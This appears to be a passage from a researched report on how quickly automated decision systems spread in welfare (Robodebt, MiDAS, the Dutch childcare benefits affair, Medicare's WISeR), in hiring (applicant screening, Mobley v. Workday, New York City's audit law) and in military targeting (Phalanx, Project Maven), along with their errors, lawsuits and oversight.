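Officials had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand. By late 2016 the scheme was starting about 20,000 reviews a week. According to *Accountability and justice*, a paper arguing for a royal commission, it raised an estimated $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, and the government pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims. The debts were unlawful because average income is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular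 fortnight. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but nobody knows how many of the debts would have survived a proper check.

Lawyers in the government's own social services department warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, from Community Legal Centres Australia, describes how a tribunal struck down averaging in many individual cases during that time. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The government finally conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

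### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake two years earlier. It switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and cut about 400 jobs around the same time. The software compared claims with employers' quarterly pay records and spread each quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. A person who had worked for one month and claimed benefits for the next two could therefore appear to have hidden income.

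The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking. The software treated a missing answer as an admission of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. In fully automated cases, no employee made any decisions. Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed the system to operate without human oversight.

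Estimates of the error rate differ in which cases they count. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's figure of 92%, which is the share of appeals that did not end in a finding of fraud. Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so this figure could overstate the error rate. A later state review, which included people who hadn't appealed, found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an employee had played some part. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but left it far too high to justify a fraud penalty.

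The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. The victims waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, after news that a gang had used Bulgarian residents' names to claim benefits, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. That year the authority introduced a machine-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but couldn't see why they had scored highly.

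The score decided who was investigated, but the ruinous repayments came from a rule that people applied. Under the authority's reading of the law, parents who could not document part of their costs had to repay the allowance for the whole year. For example, a family that had received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid its own €500 share owed all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled some families as fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans.

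In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found the use of nationality unlawful, and a parliamentary inquiry described an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned in January 2021. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the state later recognised more than 40,000. It is unclear how many of them the model picked out, because investigators also targeted all customers of particular childcare agencies.

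The affair is a weak example of a machine replacing human judgment, because an official handled each family's case after a risk model scored it, and judges reviewed many of the results. The officials and judges were enforcing a rule that made no allowance for minor errors, and a better risk model would have sent families to the same officials.

### A system that lasted

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. People call the county's hotline to report children who may be at risk. The law requires an investigation of some serious allegations, but in other cases, mostly about neglect, a call screener decides whether to send a caseworker. The tool gives the screener a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the predicted chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years.

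Like the other agencies, the county had linked its records, and since 1999 it had combined data on child welfare, jail, mental health and public benefits in one warehouse. The first version of the tool was a regression model. Unlike Robodebt or MiDAS, it was tested on past calls and went through an outside ethics review before launch, and the county published details of how it worked.

A person still decides whether to investigate. The default for the highest scores is to send a caseworker, but a supervisor can override it. A score isn't proof of neglect and doesn't trigger a child's removal, so an error leads to an unnecessary and often frightening visit, or to a missed one, rather than an automatic penalty.

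A technical error made some of the tool's early scores wrong, and call screeners overrode many of them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that, used alone, the tool would have recommended investigating about two thirds of the Black children reported, compared with about half of the other children. The data warehouse also holds much more about families who use public services than about those who pay for private care. A Stanford evaluation found that the tool modestly improved the identification of children who needed help, but that the improvement faded over time. The tool's survival is therefore better evidence that the county could correct and defend it than that it made children much safer.

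### Savings and linked data

None of these systems needed an advance in AI. Robodebt relied on division, MiDAS compared records, and the first Allegheny model used a decades-old statistical method. Only the Dutch model used machine learning, and the harm in that case came mainly from a legal rule. Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that Australia's use of algorithms to find overpayments was not new.

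Nobody showed that Robodebt or MiDAS checked these cases as well as the officials who used to check them. Without that evidence, neither system has a date of technical feasibility from which to measure an adoption lag.

All four agencies had linked data, and three also had a financial target. Australia's 2015 budget included well over A$1 billion in expected savings from stricter checks on welfare payments. The Ford School lists raising revenue among Michigan's aims for MiDAS. The Dutch authority expected its extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself. Allegheny had no comparable savings target but still moved quickly. This suggests that linked records and central control were enough for quick automation, and that pressure for savings had more effect on how carefully an agency tested its system than on how quickly it moved.

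The savings also made it harder for the agencies to notice mistakes. A lender loses money when it makes a mistake, but when Centrelink or the Michigan agency demanded money from someone who owed nothing, it often received the money and counted it as a success. People with little money had to find the errors themselves, using old paperwork.

### Cancelled systems

Robodebt and MiDAS were two of many failures. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe had paused or abandoned, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022). Some were used outside welfare, including facial recognition systems. The lawyers Whittaker and Taylor, summarising the study, write that systems were cancelled because they failed to meet their goals,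 caused serious harm, or faced opposition from communities, journalists or litigants.

The study can't show what share of systems fail, because no one has a full list of those that governments started. It also misses any harmful system that is still running. The University of Southampton's *Governments’ use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice* argues that governments introduce these systems faster than they can put protections in place. The four cases support that argument for the agencies that moved fastest, since courts, auditors and regulators mostly intervened after the system had reached full scale.

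In Austria, a regulator stepped in earlier. The public employment service developed a regression to estimate each job-seeker's chance of finding work and divide people into high, middle and low groups. It meant to concentrate expensive help, such as training, on the middle group. In one published version of the model, a woman's odds of finding work were about 13% lower than those of an otherwise identical man (a log-odds coefficient of −0.14), and the odds for someone aged 50 or over were about half those of an otherwise identical person under 30 (−0.70).

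Those numbers reflected a labour market in which employers treat women and older workers differently. Critics objected that using the numbers to allocate help could reinforce the disadvantage. The service replied that its advisers could change a person's group and would make the final decision.

Austria's public employment service had tested a system that grouped jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and planned to use it nationwide from 2021. The data protection authority stopped the rollout in August 2020. The service won its first appeal, but in December 2023 the highest administrative court reopened the case, citing the European Court of Justice's ruling that month on SCHUFA's credit scores. The court said that advisers' formal freedom to disagree with the system would not settle the matter if in practice they relied heavily on the group it assigned.

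### Benefit decisions in 2026

Recent tools can read files and draft decisions, and agencies emphasise that a person remains responsible.

| Decision | What the software does | What a human still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment appeals, Nevada | Drafts a ruling from the hearing, documents and law | A referee holds the hearing and must approve the ruling |
| Medicare approvals in six states (WISeR) | Helps contractors assess requests | A clinician must review every refusal |
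| Food-stamp checks in several states | Flags possible payment errors | Public employees decide eligibility |
| Veterans' benefits | Helps to process claims | Claims processors decide the claim |

Nevada began looking for help after the pandemic left it with a large backlog of unemployment appeals. In 2024 officials said that a referee took an average of three hours to write a decision and that Google's AI could produce one in five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*.

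Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) quotes the agency's chief information officer saying that the AI tool was already in use and that the process was four times faster. But in March 2026 the agency was still preparing to launch the tool. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The agency's director said the agency had fixed both faults. By then the backlog that had prompted the project had subsided.

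Officials' estimates suggest that the time saved will vary widely. Drafting takes about five minutes and a referee's check another 10 to 30, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. That is much less than three hours, but more than the simplest cases need, since those can be written up in as little as ten minutes.

The contract requires drafts that state workers judge correct at least 90% of the time, which would allow 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. Referees would have to catch those errors. They have a reason to read carefully because they ran the hearing, but also a reason to hurry, since a thorough check uses up the time the state is paying to save.

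Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, has moved faster. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial began in six states on 1 January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Doctors providing certain treatments can ask a private company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The companies use AI and similar tools and earn a share of the spending they prevent.

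CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from the agency that runs Medicare, explains how the company's payment is calculated. The agency starts from average past spending on the treatment in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the average is $6,000 and the company's share comes to 10%, the company earns $600 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. It also earns nothing if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal, so if one refusal in five is overturned, it earns an average of $480 per refusal. The company therefore has a stronger incentive to refuse treatment where doctors and patients are less likely to contest the decision.

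The agency also audits decisions and can withhold payment. A clinician has to confirm every refusal of advance approval, but not approvals. This protects patients from refusals by software alone, although the clinician works for a company that gains from refusing.

The early problems were mostly administrative. In February 2026 the agency told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Some had waited 23 days, though the company was supposed to issue decisions within three. Ohio's contractor missed an extended deadline to open its online portal. Washington's received a warning about blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denial. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, notes that the agency's letters to contractors do not establish that patients lost necessary care. However, a survey of 16 Washington hospitals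 found that some procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks took four to eight weeks just to be approved.

Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the agency's records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued to obtain the records. The reports of harm are complaints, so they can't show how often AI made worse decisions than the staff who review other Medicare claims.

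WISeR's critics have had some success. In April the agency delayed WISeR for two of the treatments to allow more preparation, according to *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee has approved wording that would bar federal money for the trial, and the temporary law that funds the trial expires on 11 December 2026.

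VA officials told Congress in July 2026 that AI would not replace human claims processors, but a Democratic member said some employees had reported incorrect information from the technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

Food stamps (SNAP), which help about 36 million Americans buy groceries, now put states under the same kind of financial pressure that led some agencies to automate quickly in the past. Under a 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already bought AI tools to find errors. The rate includes underpayments as well as overpayments, so a state can lower it by paying some families more. A state can also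 lower it by demanding more proof from everyone, but some eligible people would then lose their benefits.

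## How did automated screening enter hiring?

Automated screening entered hiring through the software that employers bought to track applications. Each employer decides how to hire, so no single order could put every applicant through a new system, as Centrelink did with benefit claims. Vendors added functions to the tracking software over about three decades, and by 2025 software could also conduct interviews. Most employers use tools quite different from the ones that researchers have tested most carefully.

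### From database to interviewer

Applicant-tracking software stores applications in a database and records how far each one has progressed. In the 1990s large employers began scanning paper résumés into these databases so that recruiters could search them by keyword. The databases did not automate any decisions, but they made every later step toward automated screening easier because they held all the applications in a form that software could read.

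| Stage | What the software does | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant-tracking software | Stores applications | None by itself |
| Keyword filters and screening questions | Hides or rejects applications that lack a word, licence or answer | Who is seen |
| Résumé ranking | Scores or labels each application | Who is seen first, and often who is interviewed |
| Scored video interviews | Rates recorded answers | Who goes on to meet a recruiter |
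| AI interviewers | Question applicants live and record the answers | What the recruiter knows when choosing whom to hire |

Keyword filters apply fixed rules. A hospital can sensibly use one to reject nursing applicants who say they have no licence, but a filter can also exclude good candidates who describe their skills in other words. In a 2021 Harvard Business School survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, 88% said their systems excluded qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs in this way. A filter's rules can also be illegal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, alleged that a tutoring company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled the case, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

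Résumé ranking keeps every application but influences which ones recruiters read. Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, sells a tool called Candidate Skills Match that compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application. It labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to a 2025 court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The label does not predict how well someone would do the job. If 400 people apply and a recruiter has time to read only the 40 best matches, the person ranked 41st gets no further, even though the software's output is formally advisory.

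In a recorded interview, applicants answer set questions on an online platform with no interviewer present. Avery, Ip and colleagues report in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026) that recorded interviews are replacing face-to-face ones and that employers now widely use AI to assess the answers. Early versions could make serious mistakes. Consumer Reports describes a reporter who answered one app's questions entirely in German and received six out of nine for her English. HireVue, a leading vendor, said in 2021 that it had stopped scoring facial expressions.

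### How many employers use AI to hire?

The best official evidence on American employers gives only an upper limit. The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms about 15 business functions, including human resources. Of the 18% of firms that used AI in any function in the winter of 2025–26, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and 41% for IT, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. These were the three most common functions, so no more than 41% of the firms using AI can have used it for human resources:

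18% × 41% = 7.4% of all firms

The share using AI to choose among applicants is probably lower, since human resources also includes work such as training. But the survey may miss recruiters who paste résumés into a chatbot without their firm's knowledge. Only about 10% of the businesses in the sample replied, though that was still about 117,000 responses.

Job seekers report much wider use of AI in hiring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 74.9% of 1,919 respondents said that AI had evaluated them at some point, and 12.6% were not sure. The respondents were members of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Applicants also often have to guess what software an employer uses.

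The two figures are compatible because a person who applies for many jobs needs to encounter AI only once to answer yes. If 7% of employers used AI and a person applied to 20 of them at random, the chance of encountering it at least once would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. Large employers also use AI more often and advertise more jobs.

In a survey of hiring managers, 73% said they used AI in hiring decisions, and 65% said AI automatically rejected some applicants before a human saw them (*73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds*, 2026, a news item from WICPA, Wisconsin's association of accountants). A manager can say yes on the basis of one vacancy, so the 65% figure doesn't show how many employers reject applicants this way or how many applicants are affected.

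Nearly all Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America by revenue, use software to handle job applications, but this doesn't show how many rank or reject people with AI. Articles about job hunting often claim that nearly all of them screen applicants with AI. One common source is Jobscan, a company that sells help with getting résumés past screening software. Jobscan inspected the companies' careers pages and found applicant-tracking software at about 98% of them. In 2023 the chair of the EEOC said that 99% of the Fortune 500 used "some form of automated tool" in hiring, a description that covers a simple database search.

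A lawsuit against Workday suggests how large the difference can be between the number of employers that use hiring software and the number that use its AI features. The applicants suing Workday have described applying to about 600 employers that use its software. Workday says that only 112 of those employers, or about 18%, had switched on any of the three AI features in dispute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday has an interest in a low number, and these employers are not a random sample of its customers. But if the count is right, treating all of these employers as users of AI screening would overstate its use in this group more than fivefold.

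### Amazon's model and the value of exploring

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built and abandoned a model for rating résumés. A team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 on software that gave applicants one to five stars, trained on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had found that the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers removed those effects but could not be sure that the models would not use other proxies for sex, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Reuters' sources, recruiters looked at the recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

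Amazon could find the fault because it had built the models and held the data. Most employers rent their screening tools from a vendor, and usually neither they nor the auditors they hire can see how the vendor trained the tools.

A model that learns from past hiring has a second weakness, which Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman examined in *Hiring as Exploration*. If a company has rarely interviewed people with a certain background, it knows little about how good they are. A conventional model favours backgrounds with a proven record, so the company never learns more about the others. Li, Raymond and Bergman built an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty. A simplified version might add one standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off:

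| Background | Past interviews | Hired | Estimated success rate | Standard error | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.3 points | 21.3% |
| B | 20 | 3 | 15% | 8.0 points | 23.0% |

A conventional model would always choose A, while the exploring one would select some people from B for interview. If the company hired 24 of 200 people from B, the score for B would fall to 14.3% and the algorithm would return to A. If it hired 50, the company would have found a better source of staff than A.

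Li, Raymond and Bergman tested the idea on records of applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Conventional and exploring algorithms both chose people who were more likely to be hired after an interview than those the company's recruiters had chosen. The conventional algorithms selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploring algorithm selected a more diverse group. As with bail, the researchers had to estimate outcomes for people the company never interviewed. They also measured quality by whether the company would hire someone, not by how well that person would do the job.

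In a 2020 paper, Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, reported a test of a model in live hiring for technical jobs. The candidates it chose against the judgment of human screeners were 14% more likely to pass interviews and receive an offer. This showed that résumé ranking was technically feasible for at least one kind of job. But both studies used models that learned from one company's own applicants. Tools that match résumés to postings work differently, so these results give little reason to think that those tools choose well.

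### An experiment with AI interviewers

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI interviewers on a much larger scale with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter reviewed everything and decided whether to offer a job.

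Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a difference of about ten offers per 1,000 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Only 15% of PSG's recruiters had predicted more offers after AI interviews, while 36% had predicted fewer.

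Transcripts suggest that the AI covered more of the required topics, which may explain the additional hires. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted and gave those applicants higher scores, so they may have been more lenient. Leniency alone should have led to additional hires who did worse, but among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

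When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI. But the AI phoned anyone who had not chosen in time and asked them to choose then, which may have raised its share. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average. About 5% of applicants ended their AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% of the calls had technical problems. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so PSG saved less labour than the number of automated calls implies.

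The researchers registered their plan in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid post as the company's chief AI economist after the study ended. Based on the experiment, 2025 is a reasonable date for when AI interviews became technically feasible, at least for entry-level call-centre jobs. People made every hiring decision, so the experiment did not test how well AI judges the answers, and employers that also use software to score interviews cannot rely on its results.

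### Cheap applications

PSG's figures show why employers want to automate the early steps. Its interviews took 10 to 20 minutes. Giving each of the 67,056 eligible applicants a 15-minute call would take nearly 16,800 hours, or full-time work for about 32 recruiters over the three months. That doesn't include the time needed to review answers or make offers.

Generative AI makes it easier to apply for more jobs. In June 2025 the New York Times reported that LinkedIn was receiving an average of 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier. The figure is LinkedIn's own, and a weak job market could also have contributed to the rise.

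AI also makes each application less informative. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, which gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters. They compared changes among workers with and without access. Letters from workers with access became more closely tailored to the job. Tailoring had been a sign of a promising applicant, but its correlation with callbacks fell by 52% after the tool arrived. The fall was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' job histories on the site instead.

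A recruiter who spends three minutes on each application needs five hours to read 100 and 20 hours to read 400. If the recruiter has only five hours for the 400, they must ignore three quarters of them or let software choose which to read. Applicants who expect a filter then have a reason to tailor their applications to it and to apply for more jobs, which raises the volume again.

Cui and colleagues show that AI can make cover letters less useful, and LinkedIn's figure shows that the number of applications has grown, but neither shows that this growth made employers buy ranking software. Employers were also using keyword filters decades before generative AI.

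### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over automated hiring is against a software vendor, not an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. He alleges that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that Workday is liable as the employers' "agent". In July 2024 the court let the agent claim proceed, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

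In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action, a group claim that individuals must opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test at this stage a "low bar". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), employers typically ask the court to break up the group after the two sides exchange evidence, and the judge then looks more closely. In July 2025 Lin added people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a second set of AI features, according to HR Dive.

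Workday has continued to lose preliminary arguments. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge also found it "odd" for a California company to argue that the state's civil-rights laws did not apply.

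More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent classes of applicants based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked the court to break up the age group. Workday says it "made none of the decisions they challenge", that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

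Workday also argues that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, whether or not an employer had enabled the features. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because if 200 people apply for one job, 199 will fail to get it under any system. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

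### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 tried to expose bias in hiring software through public disclosure. Since 5 July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

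The audits report an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. But publishing a low ratio could help someone sue under federal law, which gives employers a reason not to publish.

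Employers also largely decide whether the law covers them, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents the law required from 391 employers, a few months after it took effect. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices from 13. Some of the 373 employers without a report may have broken the law, but others may have used no automated hiring tool, judged that the law did not cover them or sent notices by email. Of the 26 employers that answered the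 researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published ratios therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

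In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings, which cover the law's first two years. The city department enforcing the law relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department also reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

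The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has agreed to interview employers and, where appropriate, watch demonstrations of their tools. This could help it challenge employers who claim the law doesn't cover them, because a published audit cannot show how much weight recruiters give a score. The department also has more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

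## How quickly have armed forces put AI into targeting?

Armed forces began letting machines fire at incoming missiles more than 40 years ago. Software that finds or ranks targets for people to strike is newer. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its main programme of this kind, in 2017, and every American regional command was using the resulting software by March 2026. Weapons that choose their own targets have attacked radars since the 1990s, but there is little confirmed use for anything else.

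| Use | What the machine does | What a person decides | In service since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic missile defence | Detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles | When to turn on the automatic mode, and whether to stop it | 1980 (Phalanx) |
| Target-finding software | Marks, ranks or suggests targets | Whether to strike | 2017 (Maven) |
| Terminal guidance on cheap drones | Steers the drone over the last stretch | Which target to attack | About 2024 in Ukraine |
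| Weapons that select targets | Search an area and attack what matches a stored pattern | Where and when to launch | 1990s (Harpy) |

### Missile defence

The US Navy began putting Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on its ships in 1980. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, identifies threats, fires and corrects its aim without further orders. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's effective range of about 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, which leaves an officer no time to study a screen and give an order. Aegis, the radar and missile system on American cruisers and destroyers, entered service in 1983, and the ground-based Patriot system followed soon after. Both have modes in which the crew supervises and can halt an engagement.

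The task suited automation because a fast object heading straight for a warship is almost always a missile, and the Navy could test the gun by firing targets at it and counting how many it hit.

Errors have come from both crews and machines. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Navy investigators found that the ship's system had correctly shown the plane climbing, while the crew believed it was diving towards them. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery's system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew fired, killing two airmen. Another Patriot killed an American pilot less than two weeks later. The armed forces kept both systems in service because a ship or base without one would have little protection against missiles.

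### How Maven developed

Project Maven began because American drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from one company's satellites. In 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, created a team to bring AI into military operations, run by the Marine colonel Drew Cukor. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

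The resulting platform, the Maven Smart System, puts the steps of a strike on one screen. It gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and written reports. In 2024, Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, using distance, fuel and time. A user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result.

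Maven later gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude onto classified networks. Analysts can use the model in Maven to ask questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action.

The Army refined the platform in exercises run by the 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which companies changed the software, soldiers used it in an exercise, and the companies fixed its faults. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made a model less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. The Army gave the companies goals instead of fixed specifications. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently it could hit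 targets. When he moved to Central Command, he adopted parts of Maven there too, according to the military technology site C4ISRNET.

| Measure | Before Maven | With Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in a comparable targeting cell | More than 2,000 (Iraq war) | About 20 (exercises) |
| Separate systems between spotting a target and ordering a strike | Eight or nine | One |
| Targets struck in 24 hours | About 100 | More than 1,000 (Iran, 2026) |

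Probasco's staffing figures compare a wartime cell with one in an exercise, where units fired at practice targets and nobody was trying to deceive the analysts. CSIS implies the figure of 100 targets by calling the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That baseline looks too low for a planned opening attack. On 21 March 2003 the United States and Britain fired about 500 cruise missiles at Iraq and flew hundreds of strike missions. The tenfold comparison makes more sense for targets that analysts find and approve during a war than for those they list months ahead.

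Public figures for the time spent on each target are vaguer. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had added a fivefold increase, but CSIS's account of the interview doesn't give the times in minutes. Army leaders hope units will be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. In a cell of 20 people working at that rate, with one person on each decision, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

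Maven's accuracy lagged behind its speed. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's rate could fall below 30% in snow. Central Command was already using the software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Maven was therefore technically feasible by 2024 at the latest if the measure is staff needed per target, but the armed forces adopted it before it could recognise objects as accurately as their own analysts. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

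Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years, which would mean a sixteenfold rise in two years and about 80,000 users by the spring of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command was using it by March. On Palantir's figures, use grew rapidly, but only after six or seven years of development.

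### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel said they hit more targets in the first 100 hours of the war on Iran than the American-led coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months, according to an Airwars analysis in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. By the end of the third week, the campaign had slowed from its opening-day pace to between 300 and 500 targets a day, Al-Monitor reports. O'Connor puts the total after one month at 13,000.

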